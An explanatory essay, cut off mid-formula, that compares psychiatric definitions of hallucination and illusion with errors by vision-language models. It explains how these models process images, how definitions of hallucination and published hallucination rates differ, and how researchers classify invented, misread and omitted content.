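# Hallucination as perceiving what is not in the input, and its effects on trust and decisions

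## What hallucination means in people and how a model takes in an image

A multimodal language model takes images, audio or video as well as text. It hallucinates when it reports content that its input does not contain. Suppose someone photographs a kitchen table with a plate, a knife and a blue cup on it, and asks a model what is on the table. The model lists a plate, a knife, a fork and a green cup. It has hallucinated the fork and the cup's colour. Anyone in the kitchen would notice both mistakes, but a blind person who had asked for the description, or a colleague who received only the text, probably would not.

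The fork and the cup are different kinds of error. AI researchers define hallucination in several ways, and some don't use the word for both. Psychiatrists have had a separate word for each kind since the nineteenth century.

### Hallucination and illusion in psychiatry

The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual since January 2022, defines hallucinations as sensory perceptions "occurring in the absence of the appropriate (external) stimulus", in any of the senses. It defines an illusion as "a misinterpretation of a true sensation", such as hearing voices in the sound of running water (both quoted in Langguth, Landgrebe and De Ridder, 2025, *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11*). Someone who saw the fork on that table would be hallucinating, while someone who saw the blue cup as green would be having an illusion.

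The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, makes the same distinction. It defines a hallucination as an experience that resembles perception and has "the clarity and impact of a true perception", but without external stimulation of the relevant sense organ (quoted in Foffani, 2023, *To be or not to be hallucinating*). The definition ordinarily excludes dreams and what people see and hear while falling asleep or waking up. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015) note in *Hallucinations and related concepts* that the DSM-5 keeps the previous edition's wording for illusion, a misperception or misinterpretation of a real external stimulus.

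Clinicians agree less on whether a person must believe a perception is real for it to count as a hallucination. Under the ICD-11, a person who is hallucinating may or may not know that the perception is unreal. In *Hallucinations*, an entry in the Johns Hopkins psychiatry guide, Barisas, Speed and Sedlak (2025) reserve the term "true" hallucination for cases in which the person is convinced the perception is real.

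The definition that brought the word into psychiatry also centred on conviction. In *Des maladies mentales considérées sous les rapports médical, hygiénique et médico-légal* (1838), Étienne Esquirol, chief physician of the Charenton asylum near Paris, described a hallucinating man as one with the inner conviction that he is now perceiving a sensation, when no object that could excite it is within reach of his senses. Esquirol wanted one word for all the senses. Earlier writers had spoken of visions, but he pointed out that nobody would speak of visions of hearing or of taste. Later authors often credit him with the phrase "perception without an object". Telles-Correia and colleagues think this is a mistake, because for Esquirol the patient did not perceive anything and was only convinced of perceiving.

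Esquirol placed the whole process in the brain, partly because he knew of deaf people who believed they heard and blind people who believed they saw. One of his patients, a prefect who thought himself accused of treason, heard voices in every European language he knew. The voice speaking Russian, the language he spoke least easily, was the least distinct. That fits Esquirol's explanation that a hallucinating person gives body to images and ideas supplied by memory, with no help from the senses.

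Esquirol presented a separate memoir on illusions, *Des illusions chez les aliénés*, to the Institut de France in October 1832. In an illusion, the senses are at work and an object is there, but the person mistakes its nature or cause. He described an officer lying on straw who mistook every stalk for the beak of a bird of prey and blew on the straw to drive the birds away. Healthy people have illusions too, as when a square tower looks round from far away, but they can correct the error by walking closer. According to Esquirol, the insane don't correct their illusions.

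Esquirol's distinction between illusions and hallucinations drew early objections. *Symptomatology of Insanity*, a nineteenth-century account of a course of lectures, records the complaint that some of what he called illusions were almost identical to hallucinations. The straw seen as a bird of prey is a fair example, since the stalk contributes very little to what the person sees. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, reviews more recent reasons to doubt the distinction: patients who see absent things at one time see real things wrongly at another, and particular features of a person's surroundings can set off a hallucination.

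It can also be hard in practice to tell an illusion from a hallucination, because the clinician has to know what the stimulus was. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* (2026) retells a case from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers in which a doctor asked a patient to write down his curriculum vitae. The patient insisted that the doctor had said "periculum vitae", a threat to life. This counts as an illusion, because the doctor did speak, but a listener who knew only the patient's side might record a hallucinated voice.

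### From photograph to answer

A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes in images and text and answers in text. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides these models into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that joins the two.

The language model writes the text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers, and the model does all its computation on these vectors. A photograph isn't made of tokens, so the other parts of the system turn it into vectors that the language model can use alongside those of the question.

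The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. In one common setup, which *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) adopts from the open model LLaVA-1.5, the image is 336 by 336 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14. That makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch starts out as 588 numbers. If the cup in the kitchen photograph is 42 by 42 pixels, it fills about nine patches, while the knife blade may be narrower than one patch.

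Larger photographs need more patches, and many systems therefore split them into tiles and then thin out the result. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the arithmetic. A tile of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide, merged in blocks of D by D, yields

N = HW / (D²P²)

vectors. For a tile of 448 by 448 pixels, 14-pixel patches and blocks of two by two, 1,024 patches become 256 vectors. The merging discards some information, and designers accept the loss because every extra vector costs computation.

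The encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector describing what is there. At first a patch's vector depends only on its own pixels. The encoder then passes all the vectors through layers that use self-attention, an operation in which each vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch of blue glaze can also reflect the nearby rim and handle. CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT are the most popular encoders, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). In this standard design the encoder receives the image but not the question, so it produces the same vectors whether the user asks about the colour of the cup or the number of forks.

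A third component, the projector, converts these vectors from the encoder's format. It is usually a small network, and in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) it maps each patch separately into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the converted patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (an embedding is the vector that represents a token). Engineers therefore call them visual tokens, although they don't come from a vocabulary and need not match any word. The encoder never produces a list of objects with labels such as "cup" or "blue".

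The system now joins everything into one sequence. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes it as

X = [ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ, t₁, …, tₘ],

with the projected image tokens first and the text tokens after them. Inside the language model, each position in the sequence computes a set of weights over itself and the positions before it, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information held there. The weights add up to one. A word in the answer can thus draw heavily on the nine patches of the cup, or hardly at all on any patch and mostly on the words just before it. Not every model joins image and text in this way. Vo also describes designs in which the text stays in its own sequence and separate layers, called cross-attention, fetch information from the image.

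The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image V, the question q and the part of the answer already written:

p(answer | V, q) = p(t₁ | V, q) × p(t₂ | V, q, t₁) × p(t₃ | V, q, t₁, t₂) × …

The software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the next step. If the answer so far reads "a plate, a knife and a", the next token depends on both the photograph and those six words. If that token is "fork", it becomes part of the model's input when the model goes on to the cup.

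Training sets the numbers inside these networks. In the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, engineers first train the projector alone on 558,000 image–text pairs, then train the projector and language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Recipes vary, and Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained the encoder and projector jointly with the language model. Training usually penalizes the model more the lower the probability it gives to each correct next token. The image affects training only so far as it helps to predict the words, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the penalty includes no incentive to preserve what the visual tokens originally encoded.

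### Language priors

The words are often predictable without the image. Someone who has read many descriptions of laid tables will expect "fork" after "a plate, a knife and a" without seeing a photograph. A language model is trained on far more of these descriptions. Its language prior is what it predicts from text and training alone, before it uses the image.

The prior can be measured by running the language model on the text without the picture. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) does this for sentences with a missing word. The score compares the probability of the word that the text-only model predicts, ŵ, with the probability of the word that is actually correct:

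p_ling = P(ŵ | text) / (P(ŵ | text) + P(correct word | text))

In the kitchen table example, suppose the text-only model gives "fork" a probability of 0.6 and the correct word, "cup", a probability of 0.1. The score is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. If the model's prediction is the correct word, the score is 0.5. A score close to 1 means that the text strongly favours a wrong word, so the image has to provide enough evidence to outweigh the text.

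Another way is to ask models about pictures without showing them the pictures. *HumanVQA* (2026) put 960 questions to a range of models twice, once with the image and once without it (models that cannot run without an image got a plain grey one). Accuracy was between 57 and 94 per cent with the image and between 49 and 60 per cent without. GPT-6-Luna, for instance, fell from 88.4 to 54.3 per cent. The models were given the answer options, so some of the correct answers without the image were lucky guesses, and the accuracy without images overstates how much the models knew from text.

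*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses "language prior" in a slightly different sense, to mean how much a model relies on statistical patterns in text for a given answer, rather than the expectation itself. The paper separates questions that need the image, such as "What colour is this cup?", from questions that the text alone can settle, such as "What do people usually drink coffee from?" Relying on text patterns does no harm for the second kind.

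A strong prior is also useful. Models trained only on text learn a good deal about the visible world, including the properties of objects and how they are arranged in space, and *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) treats this as knowledge that makes it easier to add vision later. If a cup is half hidden behind a plate, expecting cups to look a certain way helps the model identify it.

### How far the comparison with people goes

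The clinical distinction carries over to models fairly well because it rests on the relation between a stimulus and a report, and anyone can compare a model's input with its output. In one respect this is easier than the psychiatrist's job, because Jaspers had to know what the doctor had really said to his patient, whereas someone can open the photograph given to the model and look for a fork.

The mechanisms are also somewhat alike. Dolcini describes a family of theories, known as predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and corrects the prediction when the evidence disagrees. In these theories, hallucinations arise when expectations get too much weight relative to the evidence. A vision-language model also combines expectations with evidence from an image, and those expectations can also outweigh the evidence. But this likeness is between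 two broad descriptions, and it does not show that a brain and a language model go wrong for the same detailed reasons. Predictive processing is also only one of several competing accounts of hallucination in people.

People can also walk up to Esquirol's tower for a closer look. In the basic design described above, the encoder processes the photograph once, before the answer begins, and the language model generates the whole answer from the resulting vectors. It cannot recover detail that was lost when patches were merged, unless the surrounding software lets it request an enlarged crop.

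The largest difference is that the clinical definitions are about experience. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) objects to the word "hallucination" for text-only language models because their errors involve no perception. It prefers "confabulation", the fabrication of something plausible without intent to deceive. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) also call for care with the metaphor. The 2026 paper objects less to using "hallucination" for speech recognisers, which convert sound into text, although they too match patterns and do not hear as people do. By that reasoning, the word fits a model that converts a photograph into text better than it fits a chatbot without images.

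One clinical definition is closer to the machine case than those in the manuals. Telles-Correia and colleagues quote the psychiatrist and historian German Berrios, who defined hallucinations as "verbal reports of sensory experiences" that no relevant stimulus backs up, with or without insight. A model produces verbal reports, and we can check whether anything in the input supports them. The words "of sensory experiences" do not carry over to a model, and neither does the question of whether the patient is convinced. The fork in the answer is an error because the photograph has no fork in it, whether or not the model experiences anything.

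## When a statement counts as absent from the input

Someone can check for the fork by looking at the photograph, but other statements are harder to settle. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might call it correct. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether the answer should match the supplied text or the real world.

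### How the definition widened

In computer vision, "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work from about 2000 on super-resolution, the task of making a sharp picture from a small or blurred one. A program that enlarges a tiny face has to add details the original doesn't record, such as eyelashes, so hallucination was the purpose. The word took on a negative sense when researchers applied it to programs that describe or label images, where added detail is a mistake.

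The term "hallucination" entered language model research through machine translation. Liu and colleagues credit it to Lee and colleagues (2019), who used it for translations unrelated to the source text and studied how changes to an input sentence could cause them. These errors are fairly easy to define, since a translation should contain everything in the source and nothing else.

Maynez and colleagues (2020) counted any phrase in a summary as a hallucination if the source document did not support it, whether or not it was true. Suppose an article reports only that a company's shares fell 8 per cent, and the summary adds that the company is based in Ohio. That detail counts as a hallucination even if the company is based there.

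A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues helped make two further terms standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, such as the claim that the shares rose 8 per cent. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that nobody can verify from the source, such as the one about Ohio, though it may be true.

After people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, many researchers came to use "hallucination" for any fluent statement that is false about the world. Ji and colleagues still defined it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but later authors extended "source" to include databases and general knowledge. The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. In HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, it is defined relative to the model's training data rather than a document given to the model.

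Chen and colleagues call the older standard faithfulness, meaning agreement with the input, and the newer one factuality, meaning agreement with established knowledge about the world. They count a failure of either as hallucination. They sort unfaithful descriptions of images into three levels. Calling apples peaches is an object-level error, getting the shape and colour of a clock wrong is an attribute-level error, and placing something to the right of an object when it is on the left is a scene-level error. The fork in the kitchen is therefore an object-level hallucination, and the green cup is an attribute-level one.

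With images, faithfulness and factuality are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues list under factuality a model that mistook the Louvre for the pyramids of Egypt and another that described an X-ray of lungs affected by COVID-19 as showing healthy lungs. But both models were also wrong about what was in the picture, and a radiologist would probably say that the second had misread the X-ray. These cases differ from the peaches mainly in that a person needs special knowledge to notice the error.

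### Reference world, view and conflict policy

Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions share one structure and differ in choices that researchers usually leave unstated. Their framework requires an evaluator to state those choices.

The reference world, W, is whatever counts as the truth for the task. It might be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. Formally it has three parts,

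W = (S, H, R),

where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is a set of rules that fix which states can go with which histories.

The view, V(W, x), is the part of that world that bears on the input x and that the model can observe. The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree, for example "the document overrides general knowledge". The evaluator then breaks the model's output y into a set of separate factual claims, C(y). "A woman in a green coat is out with her dog" contains at least four: there is a woman, her coat is green, there is a dog, and the dog is hers. Finally, a truth function gives each claim c one of three values:

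T(x, c) = true, false or unknown, given W and P.

The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim in C(y) is false relative to W. In the Holmes case, the model's reply is false if W is the supplied passage and true if W is the real world.

Whether a claim is false does not depend on the view, V. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. The model had no document to consult, so V is empty, but the claim is still false because W contains the official record. V matters more for finding a remedy. For example, a search engine can enlarge the view by fetching documents, and software can enlarge it by giving a vision-language model a close-up of part of a photograph.

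In another example, a model has a document stating that Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The claim about the capital is false, but Liu and colleagues mark the population "unknown" because no document gives a figure. Under their definition, the population figure alone would not be a hallucination, even though the model made it up. It would be a hallucination under the rule that Maynez and colleagues used for summaries.

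Whether made-up content counts as false therefore depends on how complete the reference world is. Liu and colleagues describe a software agent that has to press "Submit" on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. This is a hallucination because the page's code lists every button, so a button missing from the list does not exist. A chess position is also complete, so a program can label every claim about the board without a human judge. Liu and colleagues recommend games for building tests for this reason. A photograph is complete about only some things. The picture of the kitchen table may show whether there is a fork on the table, but not what is in the drawer.

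### Six claims about one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat on a bench, with bare gravel around her feet and the Eiffel Tower behind her. A model describes it in six claims. For the framework, let W be the scene in the photograph plus well-established facts, where the photograph takes precedence in any conflict about what is visible in it. An alternative, input-based rule counts every claim that the photograph does not support as a hallucination.

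| Claim | Kind | Value in the framework of Liu and colleagues | Hallucination in that framework? | Hallucination under the input-based rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is sitting on a bench | Supported | True | No | No |
| Her coat is green | Contradicted | False | Yes | Yes |
| A dog is lying at her feet | Invented | False | Yes | Yes |
| She is in Paris | Inferred | True | No | Depends on whether inference counts as support |
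| Eiffel's company finished the tower in 1889 | True but not visible | True | No | Yes |
| She is probably waiting for someone | Hedged | None | No | Yes, if hedged claims count |

The two standards agree about the coat and the dog. The claim about the dog is false because the gravel is in plain view and there is no dog on it. But if the model had said the dog was behind the photographer, the photograph could not show whether it was there. The claim's value would be "unknown", and only the input-based rule would count it as a hallucination. A blind person relying on the description would be no better off with the second claim than with the first, since the model had no evidence for either. This is a good reason to prefer an input-based definition when studying how descriptions affect their readers.

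The claim that the photograph was taken in Paris is harder to classify, because nothing in the picture names the city and the model has to know where the Eiffel Tower stands. The inference can be wrong, since Las Vegas has a smaller copy. If W contained only what the photograph shows, the claim's value would be "unknown". But an input-based rule can't sensibly ban all inference, because recognising a bench in coloured pixels is an inference too. The rule has to allow the conclusions that an informed viewer would draw from the picture, and evaluators will disagree about borderline cases.

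The date of the tower is correct, but the photograph doesn't show it. Counting the date as a hallucination seems harsh if the model offers it as background, but not if the model writes that a plaque beside the bench gives the date 1889, because the model is then presenting the date as part of the picture. The definition of hallucination as reporting content that the input does not contain works best when evaluators apply it only to claims that the model presents as descriptions of the input. Under this rule, the dog behind the photographer still counts as a hallucination, but a date offered as background does not.

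Hedged claims are hard to judge under both standards. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to keep the hedge, so that "X is likely true" does not become "X is true", but their framework excludes such statements unless the model commits to something checkable, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". Even that is hard to check against one photograph, since the woman either is waiting for someone or isn't. An evaluator would have to collect many claims made at 70% and check whether about 70% of them are true. A model could also avoid ever hallucinating under the framework by putting "probably" in front of every claim, including the one about a dog on the bare gravel. Liu and colleagues accept that hedged claims may need their own rules.

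### What a published rate counts

These choices substantially change the measured hallucination rate. If the evaluator scores the description above as a whole, it is one answer with at least one false claim, so the model's rate is 100 per cent. If the evaluator scores each claim using the framework, two of the six are hallucinations, or 33 per cent. If the evaluator accepts only what is directly visible and also counts hedged claims, five of the six are hallucinations, or 83 per cent.

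The rates that companies and testers publish for leading models can differ even more, and some are unrelated to images. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its successor, Carbon, and 50 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

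All of these figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The original version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions that an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources. They covered six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model has no photograph to check its answer against. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, W is the published record and V is empty, as with the Nobel Prize.

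Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how readily a model guesses when it does not know. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent and gave a partial answer or declined to answer on the rest. It does not mean that 59 per cent of its answers were false.

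The figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) can be used to calculate how often two models gave wrong answers overall. GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent. Its wrong answers were thus 51 per cent of the remaining 37, or about 19 in every 100 questions. Argon answered fewer questions correctly, 50 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 15 per cent, so it gave far fewer wrong answers, between 7 and 8 in every 100.

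Because the formula leaves out correct answers, a model's rate can rise as it learns more, even if it gives the same number of wrong answers. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first answers 50 correctly and declines 40, so its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20 per cent. The second answers 80 correctly and declines 10, so its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent.

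Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops the firm's ranking, with the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions. Those 12 are roughly 57 per cent of the 21 questions the model didn't get right, and that percentage is its hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

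The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15 to 4 per cent within a month, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the test in between. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. The effort setting matters too. Carbon's rate is 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high.

Artificial Analysis (2025) designed the measure to penalise guessing, on the grounds that tests which reward right answers and ignore wrong ones encourage models to attempt everything. The measure is still useful for finding out whether a model will admit ignorance about a point of law, but it doesn't estimate how often the same model would describe a dog that isn't in a photograph.

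On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the changes to its numbers were fixes that gave its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was about 50 per cent. Given so wide a gap, the two organisations were almost certainly counting different things, and a reader cannot compare their figures without knowing what each one counted.

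### Disputes over the word

Many researchers think that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence. If a model's evidence from a photograph makes a fork 60 per cent likely, the model should say "there may be a fork" rather than "there is a fork", even though both answers use the same information. Liu and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that some errors are inevitable because training data never match the facts perfectly. On their account, these errors become hallucinations because later training scores answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know".

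Liu and colleagues reply that better calibration, meaning confidence that more closely matches how often an agent is right, can prevent a false statement without getting the task done. Suppose a web page has a Submit button that is missing from an agent's internal picture of the page. A well-calibrated agent may say that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted.

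The confidence view fits AA-Omniscience very well, because a model that doesn't know a fact and has no input to consult can only guess or decline. The confidence view fits errors about photographs less well, because the evidence for the right answer is usually in the input and the model has failed to use it. Even a perfectly calibrated model could make many errors of this kind.

Liu and colleagues are not quite consistent about what counts as hallucination. They want to reserve the word for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and they put confident guessing that training has rewarded in a separate category. Yet their formal definition depends only on whether a claim is false, so it covers confident guesses as well. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could hallucinate through overconfidence. It is simpler to define hallucinations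 as false claims and to treat poor calibration as one explanation of why a model makes them.

Other critics agree that the errors are all of one kind but want a different name for them. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* prefers "confabulation" for text-only models. That term suits the Murakami answer, where the model filled a gap in what it knew, but it suits the green cup less well because the cup was in the photograph. The Associated Press' *AI* guide for journalists notes that some people in the field prefer "confabulation" or simpler terms that avoid comparisons with mental illness. But confabulation is itself a psychiatric symptom, so only the simpler terms avoid the comparison.

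*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues for replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A chatbot produces its true and false sentences by the same process, and the paper argues that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally slips. This is a serious objection to using the word for text-only models. But if the process is what makes something bullshit, then the plate and knife in the kitchen description are bullshit as much as the fork is, and we still need a word for what is wrong with the fork. What image models write also depends partly on the picture, which is why GPT-6-Luna did so much worse on HumanVQA without the pictures, though this doesn't show that the model cares about truth.

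The most political complaint about the word "hallucination" appears in the Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, which recommends replacements for technical terms. The list calls the word a misleading analogy that lets the makers and owners of language models evade responsibility. When other software fails, people call it a bug, which the developer is responsible for fixing, but "hallucination" sounds more like something that happened to the machine.

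In August 2026, someone on the social network Bluesky asked the Associated Press to ban the word "hallucinate" from news about AI fabrications, calling it "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), the agency did not seem about to change its position but was open to discussing the question and might return to it. Its guide permits the word as long as journalists explain it as a problem with technology that produces false, inaccurate or illogical information.

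That permission is hard to reconcile with the agency's general rule against giving AI systems human characteristics, which it repeated in a post in September 2026. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the angry replies. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected that people routinely use mental language "without literal commitment". The same defence can be made for "hallucination", since a journalist can write that a model hallucinated a fork without believing that it had an experience. But the complaint about responsibility still stands, because a word that nobody takes literally can still make a defect sound like bad luck. Liu and colleagues call a ban unrealistic because the word is too well established. They are probably right, but that doesn't justify the word either.

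An experiment could test whether readers blame companies less when they see "hallucination" instead of "error". The word has not entirely helped the industry so far, since Artificial Analysis compares companies' models by their hallucination rates and Fortune reported on OpenAI's revised rate.

The proposed replacements for "hallucinate" also lose part of its meaning. The Inclusive Naming Initiative defines the verb as generating information that has no basis in fact, and its suggested replacement, "factual error", fits that definition well. But the term does not cover a model that describes a dog behind the photographer if a dog happened to be there. The description would contain no factual error, although the model had no way of knowing about the dog.

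## Inventing content and misreading content

The model that listed a fork and a green cup on the kitchen table made two kinds of mistake. The fork was an invention, a report of an object, event or property that is nowhere in the input. The green cup was a misreading, a wrong report of something that is in the input. Leaving out the knife would have been an omission, a failure to report something that is in the input and that the task called for. The task matters because no description contains everything. Failing to mention a scratch on the table is an omission if the user asked about the table's condition, but not if they asked what was on it.

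### Objects, attributes and relations

Researchers more often sort errors by what they are about. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides them into category, attribute and relation errors, much like the levels of Chen and colleagues. In a category error, the model describes an object that is absent or gives a present one the wrong name. Attribute errors include wrong numbers and actions, and relation errors are wrong positions or interactions.

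These categories don't match the distinction between invention and misreading, because a category error can be either. The model makes one when it invents the fork, and also when it calls a taxi in the picture a bus. Attribute and relation errors are nearly all misreadings, since they presuppose that the objects are there. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribute hallucination as giving a wrong property to a visible object.

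The three categories do not include omissions. Bai and colleagues list missing objects as a typical failure but say that researchers pay less attention to them, partly because people notice them less and care more about whether a description is correct. But omissions are hard to notice without seeing the picture.

One early benchmark did measure omissions. For *AMBER* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images and had annotators list every visible object in them, including background such as the floor. They then asked models to describe each image and computed two scores:

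CHAIR = 1 − (objects mentioned that are in the image / all objects mentioned)

Cover = objects mentioned that are in the image / all objects in the image

For the kitchen photograph, the annotators' list would be table, plate, knife and cup. The model mentioned a plate, a knife, a fork and a cup. One of its four objects, the fork, is not in the image, so CHAIR is 25 per cent. It mentioned three of the four objects on the list, so Cover is 75 per cent. The cup's colour affects neither score.

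GPT-4V, the strongest model in that 2023 comparison, had a CHAIR score of 4.6 per cent and a Cover score of 67.1 per cent. About one in twenty of the objects it named was not in the image, and it left out a third of the objects on the annotators' lists, though many of those were unimportant. MiniGPT-4 covered more than Qwen-VL, 63.0 per cent against 49.4, but it also had a higher CHAIR score, 13.6 per cent against 5.5. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) similarly reports that attempts to reduce omissions often lead to more inventions. GPT-4V scored best on both measures, so a better model can improve on both at once.

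### Which errors count as hallucinations

Most recent definitions cover both inventions and misreadings. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts any claim that is "unsupported by or contradicts the input". In *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply "visual hallucination" to every discrepancy between an image and the text about it. *Two Causes, Not One* also counts omissions, which it calls "omission hallucinations".

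The narrow definition reserves "hallucination" for invented content. It goes back to *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), in which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced the CHAIR score and described hallucinated objects as ones "not actually in a scene". But the score also counts misreadings, because it compares lists of object names. Suppose a photograph shows only a dog, a model calls it a wolf, and both words are on the benchmark's list. CHAIR is 100 per cent because the image contains no wolf, and Cover is zero because the model never mentioned a dog. One wrong word is therefore counted as both an invention and an omission. Rohrbach and colleagues knew that their hallucinations included misidentified objects, and they name visual misclassification as one of the main causes.

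The names for the subtypes are not settled either. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, call a claim about absent content a "perceptual" hallucination and a wrong account of visible content a "semantic" one. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, instead use "perceptual" for errors in extracting information from the image, such as failing to recognise an object. Calling the taxi a bus would be a semantic hallucination under the first scheme and a perceptual one under the second.

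### The SHEEP dataset

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how well people can tell inventions from misreadings. The researchers collected 20,000 answers to questions about images and had three people check each one. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 5,000 answers each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, produced 18,400 of the answers. For the other 1,600, people wrote 400 answers containing deliberate mistakes, and the researchers machine-translated each into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

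The images and questions came from HaloQuest and VISaGE, two collections designed to be difficult. HaloQuest includes questions with false premises, and VISaGE has pictures of unusual things, such as three-legged cats and boats used as ambulances. The dataset is therefore good for studying kinds of error but is little help in estimating how often models err on ordinary photographs.

The researchers recruited twelve annotators for each language, mostly European university students, though one French annotator dropped out. The annotators marked the wrong words in each answer and gave each marked passage one of five labels. "Invention" covers things that are not in the image, and "mischaracterization" covers things that are in the image but described incorrectly. "OCR problem" (for optical character recognition) covers misread text, such as a STOP sign read as SHOP, "miscounting" covers wrong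 quantities, and "other" covers the rare remaining errors. The annotators ignored omissions. They were told to accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background, but to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" if the beach could be anywhere.

The table compares these labels with the categories of Bai and colleagues.

| Error | Kind | Category in Bai and colleagues | Label in Mickus and colleagues |
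|---|---|---|---|
| A fork that isn't there | Invention | Category | Invention |
| A taxi called a bus | Misreading | Category | Mischaracterization |
| A blue cup called green | Misreading | Attribute | Mischaracterization |
| Two people reported as three | Misread number or invented person | Attribute | Miscounting |
| A cup in someone's hand reported as on the table | Misreading | Relation | Mischaracterization |
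| A knife left out | Omission | None | None |

Mickus and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On items where all the annotators saw a hallucination, alpha for the choice of label was 0.43 for randomly selected model answers, 0.50 for model answers that another model, Gemma 3, had preselected for a better balance of errors, and 0.63 for the human-written answers. The annotators therefore agreed on the kind of error much more often than by chance, but far from always. Agreement was probably highest on the human-written answers because each was supposed to contain a single type of mistake that an annotator could find by looking at the image.

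The annotators also disagreed about whether an answer contained any hallucination. Here alpha was 0.41 for the random answers, 0.46 for the preselected ones and 0.57 for the human-written ones. With only two options, the version of alpha that the researchers used reduces to

α = 1 − 2d,

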